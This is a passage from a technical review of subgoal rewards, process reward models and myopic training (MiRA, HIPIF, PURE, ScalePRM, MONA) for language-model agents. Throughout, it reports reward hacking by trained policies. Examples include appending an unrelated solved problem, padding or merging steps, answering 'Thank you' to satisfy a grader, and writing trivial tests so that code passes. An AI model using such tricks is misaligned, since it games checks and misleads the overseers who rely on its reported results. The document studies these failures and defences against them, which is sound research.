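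In ELLM (2023), the language model suggests goals that suit the agent's situation. The agent earns a reward when a description of what it just did has an embedding similar to that of a suggested goal. This is a loose check, because "open the door" and "close the door" can have similar embeddings. In other methods, such as Eureka (2023), the language model writes the reward function as a program and revises it based on the results of training an agent with it. Klissarov and colleagues note that language models can also give feedback on behaviour or act directly as the policy.

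### How MiRA turns milestones into reward

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent with *milestones*, which are subgoals stated in words, each with a check for whether the agent has reached it. Their method, MiRA, comes from Google DeepMind. The agent is Gemma 3 12B, a small open language model. It reads a simplified version of the current page and a record of its past actions, then clicks, types or ends the task. The task itself gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

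MiRA adds the following steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, reads the task and a screenshot of the starting page and writes a fixed number of milestones, four in the published prompt. If the task is to find the grand total of an invoice, the milestones are to go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and identify the total.
2. The agent attempts the task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks which milestones it has completed after each step.
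3. If the attempt succeeds, a formula turns these marks into a progress label between 0 and 1 for every step.
4. A second critic, the *potential critic*, learns to predict the labels from the task, the page and the past actions.
5. The agent's reward for each step increases by a fraction α of the change in predicted progress.

The main critic, which estimates the agent's chance of success, trains only on whether attempts succeed. After each training phase, the system picks new tasks similar to those the agent failed.

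If there are K milestones, and the agent completes number j at step tⱼ and the next one at step tⱼ₊₁, the label for a step t in between is

p(t) = [j + (t − tⱼ) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)] / K

Wang and colleagues give an example with three milestones. The agent completes the first at step 2, the second at step 4 and the third at step 6, then spends three more steps checking the page and ending the task. The formula treats the third milestone as complete only at step 9, when the attempt ends. The label at step 3 is (1 + 1/2)/3 = 0.5, and at step 7 it is (2 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87. With α = 0.3, the value that worked best, and a critic that predicts the labels perfectly, the extra reward is:

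| Steps | Progress at the end | Progress per step | Extra reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 3–4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 5–9 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If the label had reached 1 at step 6, the last three steps would have earned nothing extra, and the agent would have had less reason to finish properly.

The labels depend only on the timing of the milestones, so step 3 gets 0.5 even if the agent did nothing useful in that step. To limit this, the initial training data for the potential critic excluded attempts of 15 steps or more and attempts that repeated an action more than five times. Every milestone counts equally, so opening a menu is worth as much as filling in a long form. By contrast, SARM's labels for folding shirts gave longer stages a larger share of the progress.

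### What the progress score can change

MiRA's extra reward is

α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where P is the predicted progress. Unlike true potential-based shaping, this formula leaves out the discount factor, which is 0.9 in these experiments. The agent could therefore gain slightly by making and losing the same progress repeatedly. But the gain is only 0.01 for a third of the total progress, so few agents would learn such a loop when success is worth 1.

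A larger problem is that the published procedure doesn't reset the score to zero when an attempt ends. An agent that reaches two of three milestones and then fails keeps about 0.2 in extra reward, before discounting. The extra reward for reaching all the milestones is at most 0.3, but that isn't negligible, because a success ten steps away is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Wang and colleagues say that their method takes a pragmatic approach to reward shaping and doesn't meet the theory's strict conditions. They also argue that the extra reward doesn't bias the agent away from the real task, because the main critic learns only from final success. That argument doesn't hold, because the policy itself trains on the extra reward.

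Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success. One action raises this to 60% but makes no measured progress. Another raises it only to 55% but gains 0.3 in progress, for an extra reward of 0.09. The policy update partly relies on a one-step comparison, which gives

first action: 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.04

second action: 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.085

The update therefore favours the action that is less likely to succeed. In true potential-based shaping, the critic's estimates would shift by the same score, and the extra reward would cancel out.

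MiRA computes the extra reward after the attempt ends and uses the same version of the critic for the whole trajectory, so the learned score doesn't change before the agent leaves a state.

Wang and colleagues also tried different values of α:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

With α at 0.5 or above, the agent did worse than with no milestone reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent pursuing milestones instead of completing the task, which would make it a case of reward hacking. They suggest gradually withdrawing the milestone reward during training, but haven't tested this.

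### How much the milestones add

The test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, the code-hosting site GitLab, a map, a shop and the shop's administration pages. According to the abstract, MiRA raised Gemma's success rate from 6.4% to 43.0%. Most of that gain came from other parts of the training:

| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None for this task | 6.4% |
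| Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning without the potential critic | About 35% |
| Fine-tuning, then the full method | 43.0% |

Imitating demonstrations accounts for about 24 of the 37 percentage points, and reinforcement learning without milestones adds about four more. The potential critic adds about eight points, or 13 tasks out of 165, which is still a sizeable improvement. WebRL, an earlier method without milestones, reached 35.1% with the same model, although its published version with Llama 3.1 8B reached 38.8%.

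When each agent had eight attempts per task, the milestone components also raised the share of tasks solved at least once by 7.5 points, so they seem to help the agent solve new tasks as well as repeat its successes more reliably. The gains over WebRL on the same model were largest on GitLab (from 43.3% to 56.7%) and the shop's administration pages (from 40.0% to 54.3%), where tasks often follow a fixed procedure. On the map, both methods scored 30.8%.

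The 43.0% success rate may slightly overstate MiRA's performance. Wang and colleagues say they chose α on held-out tasks, but all five success rates in their table of α values match whole numbers of successes out of 165, the size of the test set. If they tuned α on the test tasks, the result would favour MiRA. The best rate in that table is below 43.0%, so those runs probably used less training than the final one.

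Milestones help least on types of task where the agent never reaches the first one. It then produces no successful attempts for the potential critic to learn from, and the extra reward gives it little guidance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours tasks whose early stages the agent can already manage.

### Every milestone met, and the task failed

Wang and colleagues also checked how closely the milestones matched success, using attempts by a MiRA-trained agent. Of the attempts that met every milestone, 79% succeeded (precision). Of the successful attempts, 60% met every milestone (recall). In the rest, the agent skipped at least one milestone but found another valid way to do the task.

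The share of milestones completed is a better guide to whether an attempt succeeded than whether all of them were completed. Given one successful and one failed attempt chosen at random, the successful one has the higher share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. This supports using milestones as a graded score. An agent trained to complete all of them would sometimes take unnecessary steps, such as fetching the key when the door is already open.

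For some tasks, an agent can meet all the published milestones and still fail. One task is to like every submission by a certain user in a forum, but the last milestone is only to repeat the action for the other visible posts, so an agent that stops at the end of the first page would meet it. Another task, listed under the shopping site, is to find recent models of Xbox controllers, but its first milestone is to search Wikipedia. Following that milestone would take the agent out of the shop, and an agent that finds the answer in the shop would skip it.

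The checker can also make mistakes. An attempt may appear complete because the milestones left out part of the task or because the checker marked one that the agent never reached. The precision figure combines both errors, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often the checker agrees with people. They did compare a different tool, which sorts failed attempts by cause, with human labels, and it matched them on 37 of 40 examples. They also chose the prompt for writing milestones by revising it until it did best on this kind of validation, so the milestones may match success less well on new websites.

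After training, the agent got stuck, usually by repeating the same actions, in about 21% of attempts, down from about 33% after fine-tuning alone. But it ended about 31% of attempts with a wrong result, more than before. Wang and colleagues saw this increase in every agent they trained and give two reasons for it. Ending a task successfully earns a large reward, so the agent learns to end tasks even when success is uncertain. And the model that judges success during training mostly checks whether the agent reached the right page, and often misses errors in the answer.

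The potential critic may add to the problem. It is trained only on successful attempts, in which progress always rises to 1 as the agent finishes, so it could give a high score to a wrong ending that looks like a right one.

Wang and colleagues prefer these failures to getting stuck because the agent now gets further through the task, which is a reasonable measure of how well it navigates. For someone relying on the agent, though, a wrong answer, such as an incorrect invoice total, can be worse than a loop because it is harder to notice.

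### A checklist during the task

Milestones can also help without training. In a second method, SGO, Gemini 2.5 Pro does the task itself and keeps a checklist of milestones. Before each action, it checks its history for which milestones it has reached, whether the current one is complete and what remains. If a milestone is still open, the model plans its next action to complete that milestone.

This raised the success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%. The share of attempts that got stuck fell from 48% to 40%, while wrong endings rose from 9.5% to 12.0%, a smaller version of the change seen with MiRA. Since SGO involves no training, a reward for ending tasks can't explain the rise in wrong endings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent reaches final pages it couldn't reach before, so it has more chances to give a wrong answer.

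The checks take about 17 seconds per step on average. With a limit of 256 reasoning tokens per step, the model succeeded about 24% of the time. Its success rate rose to about 32.5% with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but fell to about 26% with 16,384. The checklist therefore seems to need a moderate amount of reasoning to be useful.

The same model acts and marks its own progress, which makes careless checks more likely. In a published example, the first milestone is to open GitLab and log in to the right account. The agent marks this complete because it opened GitLab's address, without checking the account. It was probably logged in, since it later reached the to-do page, but this kind of check wouldn't reveal whether it was using someone else's account.

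### Penalties for visible mistakes

In *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the agent, a small language model called Qwen2.5, writes its own subgoals as it goes, but the method never rewards it for completing one. After each step, the agent judges whether the current subgoal is complete. If so, it writes the next one and takes a first action towards it. If not, it works out what to try next. It also replaces the detailed history of each finished subgoal with a short record, so that it doesn't have to reread everything it has done.

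The agent gets 10 for completing the task and nothing for failing. It can also lose 0.1 on a step for any of these reasons:

- The subgoal doesn't name any object or place in the environment.
- The attempt succeeds overall, but one of its subgoals ends with a message such as "Nothing happens".
- The agent takes the same action and gets the same response for the third time within a subgoal.
- The output isn't in the required format.

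These rules use the environment's own text, so they don't need a model to judge progress. They are also less open to reward hacking. An agent can avoid the repetition penalty by declaring its subgoal complete and starting another, which restarts the count, but the penalty is only 0.1 and new subgoals earn no reward. Diao and colleagues give the lower risk of reward hacking as a reason for the design, although they don't test for it directly.

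A penalty's effect depends on how the other attempts at the same task turn out. HIPIF scores each step relative to all the steps in eight attempts, subtracting their average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If half the steps come from successful attempts, the average and the standard deviation are both about 5. The penalty then hardly matters, because an ordinary step in a successful attempt gets a training signal of +1.00 and a penalised one gets +0.98.

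Now suppose all eight attempts fail, and one step in ten has a penalty. The average is −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so penalised steps get −3 and the rest get +0.33. The agent therefore learns to avoid obvious mistakes before it has solved the task once, whereas without penalties all the scores would be the same and it would learn nothing from the group. However, it also learns to repeat all the unpenalised steps from those failed attempts, including useless ones.

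Diao's group tested HIPIF in ALFWorld and VirtualHome, which are text-based simulations of household tasks, and in ScienceWorld, which has simple science experiments. They compared it with GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps but doesn't use subgoals. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the success rates were:

| Method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIPIF | 96.1% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
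| HIPIF without penalties | 90.3% | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| HIPIF without reflection | 87.8% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| HIPIF without subgoals or shortened history | 73.9% | 46.9% | 43.1% |
| GiGPO | 93.8% | 60.9% | 58.1% |

The penalties add between five and eight points, and without them HIPIF does worse than GiGPO in all three environments. The full method's lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is only about three of the 134 test tasks, so the ScienceWorld result is more convincing. Combining HIPIF with GiGPO worked best in every environment.

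The last ablation removes both the subgoals and the shortened history, so it doesn't show which matters more. A test without training suggests that subgoals alone aren't enough. When GPT-4o was prompted to divide ALFWorld tasks into subgoals and shorten its history, its success rate fell from 48.0% to 42.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 60.3% to 47.3%, although SGO's checklist had helped the same model on websites. The prompted models may have dropped details they still needed when they shortened their history, while SGO mainly adds information.

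The agent's judgement of its own progress is still a weak point. In one ALFWorld task, it has to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. A version without the reflection step placed the first roll and started looking for the second, but moved on to placing the second before finding it, and failed. The full version detected that the second roll was still missing and kept looking. The agent receives no direct penalty for falsely claiming that a subgoal is complete, so it mostly has to learn from whether the whole task succeeds.

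The rules also depend on an environment that reports failed actions predictably. Many websites don't, and an order for the wrong product produces the same confirmation page as an order for the right one. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests use structured observations and actions, and that the method may need additional components in more open settings.

### Subgoals recognised from images

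*Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) uses language models to divide up a task and write reward code, and a separate image model to track progress. The paper tests this method, SKILL-LR, in small grid worlds, including DoorKey, a version of the key-and-door task.

A language model proposes several lists of subgoals. The researchers train an agent with each list and keep the list that gives the highest average return. In DoorKey, a list with three subgoals (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) worked better than one with five, which added walking to the key and walking to the door. Adding correct milestones therefore doesn't necessarily help.

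CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then identifies the current subgoal from a picture of the grid. The language model also writes several reward functions, tests them in the environment and picks one. The chosen function converts each step into a set of numbers that depend on the current subgoal. After every step, another network uses these numbers to predict the attempt's final return, and the agent's reward is the change in that prediction. For example, if picking up the key raises the predicted return from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward for that step is 0.3.

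Like MiRA, SKILL-LR rewards the agent when an estimate improves. MiRA adds this reward to the reward for success, but SKILL-LR trains the policy on the redistributed reward alone, so nothing else in the policy's reward corrects wrong predictions.

CLIP learned to identify the current subgoal by training on labels that a program derived from the grid's internal state. The program labels a state "pick up the key" whenever the agent isn't holding the key, and "open the door" when the agent has the key but the door is still closed. The label is wrong if the agent drops the key after opening the door, because the program returns to "pick up the key" although the agent no longer needs it. In this case, CLIP correctly identified the subgoal as reaching the goal. A reward based on the program's label would have encouraged the agent to go back for the key.

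In DoorKey, SKILL-LR came close to the best possible return within a few hundred thousand steps, sooner than all the methods it was compared with. A version that scored each step against the whole task instead of the current subgoal learned more slowly and less consistently, which suggests that tracking the subgoal helped. But PPO, trained only on the environment's reward, eventually caught up and sometimes finished with a return about 5% higher, possibly because SKILL-LR learned from predictions of the reward instead of the real reward.

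In a harder task with two locked doors in a row, SKILL-LR achieved the highest return, and PPO improved much more slowly. The other methods that redistribute reward broke down numerically in at least two of the three runs, so their scores are weak evidence of how useful subgoals are. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison ran only four random seeds in DoorKey and three in the harder task. The learning curves also don't appear to include the experience used to compare lists of subgoals, so SKILL-LR's speed advantage may be smaller when an agent has only one task to learn.

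## Learned graders of single steps and how they are exploited

A language model solving a maths problem writes out its reasoning in steps. A *process reward model* is a learned model that scores each step, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the complete solution. Rewarding a reasoning step resembles rewarding a subgoal, because both reward the agent before the outcome is known. But the environment determines whether an agent has reached a subgoal such as holding a key, whereas the language model itself determines where each reasoning step begins and ends.

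The comparison of process and outcome feedback for language models began with Uesato et al. (2022) and Lightman et al. (2023). Lightman et al. also released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human-labelled steps from solutions to 12,000 maths problems.

### How a step gets its score

A process reward model reads the problem, the steps so far and the current step, and outputs a score r, usually between 0 and 1. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, explain, training typically minimises a classification loss for each step:

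loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Here y is 1 if the step is labeled "correct" and 0 if it is labeled "incorrect". A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 for a correct step and 2.30 for an incorrect one, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Human labels are expensive, so a common substitute is to have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step's label is 0.75. This label measures the step's value rather than its correctness. Restating the problem, for example, is a correct step that may leave the chance of success unchanged. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such labels are often worse than human ones, perhaps because a model can recover from a bad step and still get the answer right.

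One use for these graders is to choose among finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, scored 1,024 answers to each problem in a standard maths test. The answer their grader preferred was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. Unlike the model that wrote those answers, a model trained with reinforcement learning can adapt to the grader. Liu and colleagues find the advantage of process rewards less clear in that setting. Outcome rewards sometimes work better, and reward hacking can be severe.

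### Appended problems, padded solutions and single steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained graders without using correct answers. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. They then used the grader's scores to train a policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For each problem, the policy wrote 16 solutions, and the training algorithm scored them relative to one another, as in HIPIF. The exploit the policy found depended on how the researchers turned the grader's output into reward.

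The simplest reward was the grader's final verdict on the whole solution:

reward = y, where y is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect"

The policy learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, it answered 2.5 to a question about a morning walk, where the right answer was 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received full reward. Training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. An outcome reward model failed in the same way after about 400 updates, so this exploit is not specific to grading steps. Rahman's group stopped it by giving zero reward unless the solution contained exactly one answer and nothing after it.

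They next mixed in the share of steps that the grader marked correct, k out of n:

reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

This led to *step inflation*, in which the policy pads its solution with easy steps. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later, with the same correct answer. The longer solution uses separate steps for remarks such as noting that a number is written in base b. It also wrongly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, and corrects this a few steps later. If the grader marks that step wrong, the penalty is 0.4/39, or about 0.010, compared with about 0.021 for one wrong step in a 19-step solution.

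These amounts are small, but the training algorithm magnifies them. If the grader accepts all 16 solutions to a problem, each gets the same 0.6 for its verdict, so their rewards differ only in the step average. Dividing by the standard deviation can then give a slightly longer solution a strong positive signal.

A third reward, which Rahman's group took from earlier work, gives each of a solution's K steps +1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it is wrong. The policy responded with *step collapse*, putting its entire solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns 1/1, while ten correct steps earn only 1/10 each. But ten tenths also add up to 1, so the division alone doesn't favour a single step. The method also subtracts the average step reward μ from every step and divides by the standard deviation σ. At the start of a solution with K correct steps, the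 training signal from the steps is therefore

(1 − Kμ) / σ

If most solutions have ten correct steps, μ is about 0.1. A ten-step solution then gets roughly 0, a single-step solution gets 0.9/σ and a twenty-step solution gets −1/σ, although all three are correct. Merging steps also made errors harder to catch, because the grader usually marked the opening part of the single step as correct.

The grader was still useful when the reward relied on its verdict and the format check. Average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 34.5% before reinforcement learning to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for matching the known answers. This grader wrote an explanation before judging each step, and one that judged steps without explaining them led to only 44.1%. On a set of three tests, the most accurate method ignored the training signal for a step when it conflicted with the grader's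 judgement. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, this method also led the policy to pad its solutions, because the grader missed most errors in very long ones.

### Crediting a solution by its worst step

Cheng's group trained its grader on PRM800K and treated every blank line as a boundary between steps. When the return was the usual sum of future rewards, training collapsed after about 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five maths tests had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

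One cause was that the grader gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to steps that carried it out wrongly. Training on the sum of these scores made the policy more likely to plan and less likely to solve. In one example, the policy lists seven stages for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never calculates its value.

Their method, PURE, gives a solution credit according to its worst step. The return from step t is

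G = the lowest score from step t onwards, up to and including the worst step
G = 0 after the worst step

Suppose one solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another's score 0.8 and 0.7. Summing the scores ranks the first solution higher, 2.0 to 1.5, despite its bad step. Taking the minimum instead ranks it lower, 0.2 to 0.7, and gives its first step a return of only 0.2, so the step is no longer highly rewarded for leading up to a mistake.

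PURE implements this by multiplying each score by a weight and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The weights are proportional to exp(−score/T), so low scores get almost all the weight when T is small. With T = 0.1, PURE's setting, the weighted scores in the example add up to 0.20 and 0.73, close to the true minimums.

The minimum kept training stable for over 200 updates but did not end reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues describe two other exploits besides planning without solving:

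- **One step.** An alternative version of PURE subtracted an average score per step, which penalised longer solutions. The policy learned to avoid blank lines and wrote its whole solution as one very long step. This is nearly the same flaw as in the ScalePRM experiment.
- **No steps.** The policy answered "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The grader scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error.

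When PURE used only process rewards, training eventually reached the "no steps" exploit in every run. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the process reward kept rising after update 270 while accuracy fell sharply. Adding *verifiable rewards*, which a program gives for matching a known answer, prevented this. The researchers supplied answers for only 800 of about 8,000 training problems. Average accuracy on the five tests was:

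| Starting model | Before training | Verifiable rewards only | Process rewards only | Process rewards plus 10% verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination did best with all three models, but where it averaged 53.3%, nearly all of its lead came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. It scored 82.5% there, while the other two methods scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, all three methods averaged between 45% and 46%. The 49.3% seems to be an error, since the five published scores behind it average 48.3%. These figures come from the best saved version of each policy, so they leave out the damage from later reward hacking. The clearer benefit is speed, as the policies with process rewards needed only about 30% as many updates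 to match the accuracy of verifiable rewards alone.

Verifiable rewards didn't prevent every collapse either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in the combined method, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer and so passed the answer checker. Accuracy collapsed within five updates. Giving these solutions no reward hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

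### When the agent decides what counts as a step

The exploits differ because each way of combining scores favours a different way of dividing the solution. Take the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 again, and suppose the policy rewrites its solution without improving the reasoning:

| Change | Scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Split a good step in two | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
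| Leave out the bad step | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Merge everything, with a grader that judges only the opening | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Scoring a response by its lowest step score doesn't reward padding, because adding a step can never raise the minimum. But leaving out a hard step can raise it, and a policy that writes only "Thank you" leaves out every hard step. Averaging the step scores rewards both padding and omission. A designer can block each exploit with a format rule or a length penalty, but the policy still controls how many steps there are and where they end, so it can manipulate the decomposition.

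Subgoals in an environment are usually harder to exploit in this way. An agent can't pick up a key twice unless the environment lets it drop the key, and MiRA's agent can't add milestones because another model writes them in advance. Rewarding the change in an estimate, as MiRA and SKILL-LR do, can also help, because padding then adds no reward and splitting a useful step only divides its reward in two. The policy could still write text that inflates the estimate.

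Counting causes similar trouble outside step-by-step solutions. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers and write critiques of them. Checking only the verdict gives weak feedback because a guess is right half the time, and they found flawed critiques behind 20–30% of correct verdicts. So they added a reward for matching human critiques, which the model could earn only if its verdict was correct. Scoring the share of human points that the model covered tended to cause reward hacking, since a model can raise that share by making more points, so they chose a measure that also penalises points the human didn't make.

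### Process rewards for agents that use tools

A tool call has a clearer boundary than a reasoning step because the agent has to stop and wait for a result, but the agent still chooses how many calls to make. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned process rewards for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. With a fixed weight on these rewards, it did worse on all but one type of task than an agent trained only on outcomes. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The paper suggests that the agent overused the rewarded behaviour and ran short of turns for editing.

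Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed most of this. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone, so in this case the process rewards did little for performance even when the agent didn't exploit them.

Other experiments are more favourable. *HaPRL* (2026) trained visual search agents based on four models, and process rewards beat outcome rewards on every benchmark with every model. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 44.26 with process rewards, compared with 33.98 with outcome rewards alone. But it scored 40.07 before either kind of training, so over half of the gap comes from outcome training making it worse. Process rewards improved on the original model by about four points.

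The paper's explanation is that an outcome reward treats all correct attempts alike, so it can't favour a careful search over a lucky guess. Like HIPIF's penalties, process scores can distinguish between attempts even when they all succeed or all fail (*ARBOR*, 2026).

Process rewards also helped data-analysis agents in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026). Accuracy reached 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, higher than with outcome rewards alone. The agent trained only on outcome rewards stopped improving after about 200 updates as its choices became less varied, while the agent with process rewards kept exploring and improving.

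The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats outcome-only training as a cause of reward hacking in agents. An agent can call a search tool, ignore the results and guess the answer from memory, and a reward for correct answers won't discourage this. The survey recommends checking individual tool calls. *RLVP* (2026), however, describes most learned step-by-step rewards for agents as fragile under optimisation. These views are compatible, because a grader can detect a fault that the outcome doesn't reveal and still have flaws that the agent can exploit.

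Several recent systems therefore use process feedback only to take reward away. In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the outcome determines whether the agent solved the task, and penalties can cancel or reverse the credit for malformed, repeated or failed tool calls. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) combines positive process rewards with penalties. One of its positive rewards depends partly on a language model's judgement of whether the agent kept fixing and retrying its work, and an agent could score well on this by running the same test command several times. A separate program therefore gives each tool call −1 if it matches a known trick, such as repeating a command, and 0 otherwise. Adding calls can't raise the agent's total score from this program, but the program catches only tricks its designers thought of.

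*OASES* (2026) gives search agents positive rewards but ties them to the final answer. After each search, the system scores how well the agent could answer the question with what it has found, using the same rule as for the final answer. The reward is the change in that score. If the score goes from 0.2 to 0.5, stays at 0.5 and then rises to 0.9, the three searches earn 0.3, 0 and 0.4. The total depends only on the first and last scores, as in potential-based shaping.

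*TACO* (2026) similarly compares the agent's answers with and without the result of a tool call, and gives the call negative credit if it makes the answer worse. Both methods need a reliable way to score answers, which is easier to find for factual questions than for open-ended work such as video editing.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests graders by comparing their judgements with human labels for individual steps, and *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests process reward models on a range of tools. These tests measure how well a grader judges a fixed set of attempts, but training pushes a policy towards attempts that the grader overrates. In Rahman's experiments, the grader that led to the best policy outscored GPT-4o at finding errors, yet without a format check it gave full marks for solving the wrong problem.

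Step-by-step feedback should help most on long tasks, but there is less evidence about how well it works on them. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that several earlier process-reward methods for search agents were never tested on questions that take dozens of searches and page visits to answer.

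## Decomposition as a defence against reward hacking

The policies that padded, merged or skipped steps in their maths solutions were exploiting graders that judged one step at a time. Judging single steps can also be part of a defence against reward hacking. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer, the person or program that supplies the reward, can judge a short step more reliably than a long plan.
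2. An agent trained only on the judged merit of its current step gains nothing by preparing a later exploit.
3. Dividing a task into short steps should therefore remove exploits that need several steps.

The second premise is about which rewards count towards an action, and dividing a task doesn't change that. A policy trained on scores for single steps usually still maximises their sum, so a bad early step can increase the total by raising later scores.

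### Credit for one step at a time

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a training method around the second premise.

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary and none of them is enough alone. For example, an agent might drop a key so that it can collect the pickup bonus again, although dropping the key earns nothing by itself. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it can react to.

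In state sᵢ, an ordinary agent learns to pick the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

A MONA agent learns to pick the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only through approval. The overseer must judge whether the action seems useful without observing what it leads to.

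Approval is a kind of reward shaping, but unlike potential-based shaping, it doesn't cancel over an episode, because rewards from later steps don't count towards the agent's objective. It can therefore steer the agent away from the strategy with the highest return when that strategy is an exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues prove which variables an agent has an incentive to control, using a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward used in its training. For an ordinary agent, such paths run through every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, they run only through the current step's state, immediate reward and approval. A MONA agent therefore has no incentive to set up a later exploit, but it does have one to make its current action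 look good to the overseer.

This doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Steps that each look good can accidentally add up to an exploit, and a model may have learned to cheat in some other way. A shorter horizon doesn't guarantee a lower return either. In a small decision problem that the group constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Tests that are too easy to pass

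In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a short Python problem and then writes code to solve it. A fixed model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is the share of the agent's own tests it passes, minus a penalty for length. The tests' score counts a tenth as much as the code's.

An agent can exploit this by writing correct tests that are trivial to pass. Suppose varied tests score 0.9 and the code then passes 60% of them, while ten copies of one easy test score 1.0 and the code passes them all. Without discounting or the length penalty, the choice of tests is worth:

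| Tests | Score for the tests | Later score for the code | Ordinary training counts | MONA counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Ten copies of an easy one | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

The ordinary agent gains 0.41 by choosing the easy tests. The MONA agent gains only 0.01, which in this example comes from easy tests being less likely to contain mistakes. That remaining incentive is a single-step exploit, which MONA doesn't address.

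Farquhar's group told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and trained it on 649 problems with ten random seeds per method. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower than the MONA agent's. On a problem that required capitalising the first and last letter of each word in a string, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

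After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The length penalty probably made the exploit more attractive. It subtracts between 0.2 and 1.0 from a typical solution's reward, which is large compared with the maximum of 1 for passing every test, and easy tests allow much shorter code.

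Both agents received the same kind of score at each step, and neither had an overseer that checked coverage. The only difference was that ordinary training passed the code's score back to the test-writing step and MONA did not. It was therefore restricting credit to the current step that prevented the exploit, not dividing the task into separately scored steps.

Hierarchical agents could also learn multi-step exploits. HIRO's manager learns from the task's reward over the whole episode, so it could learn such an exploit through its choice of subgoals, even if the worker's tasks are short.

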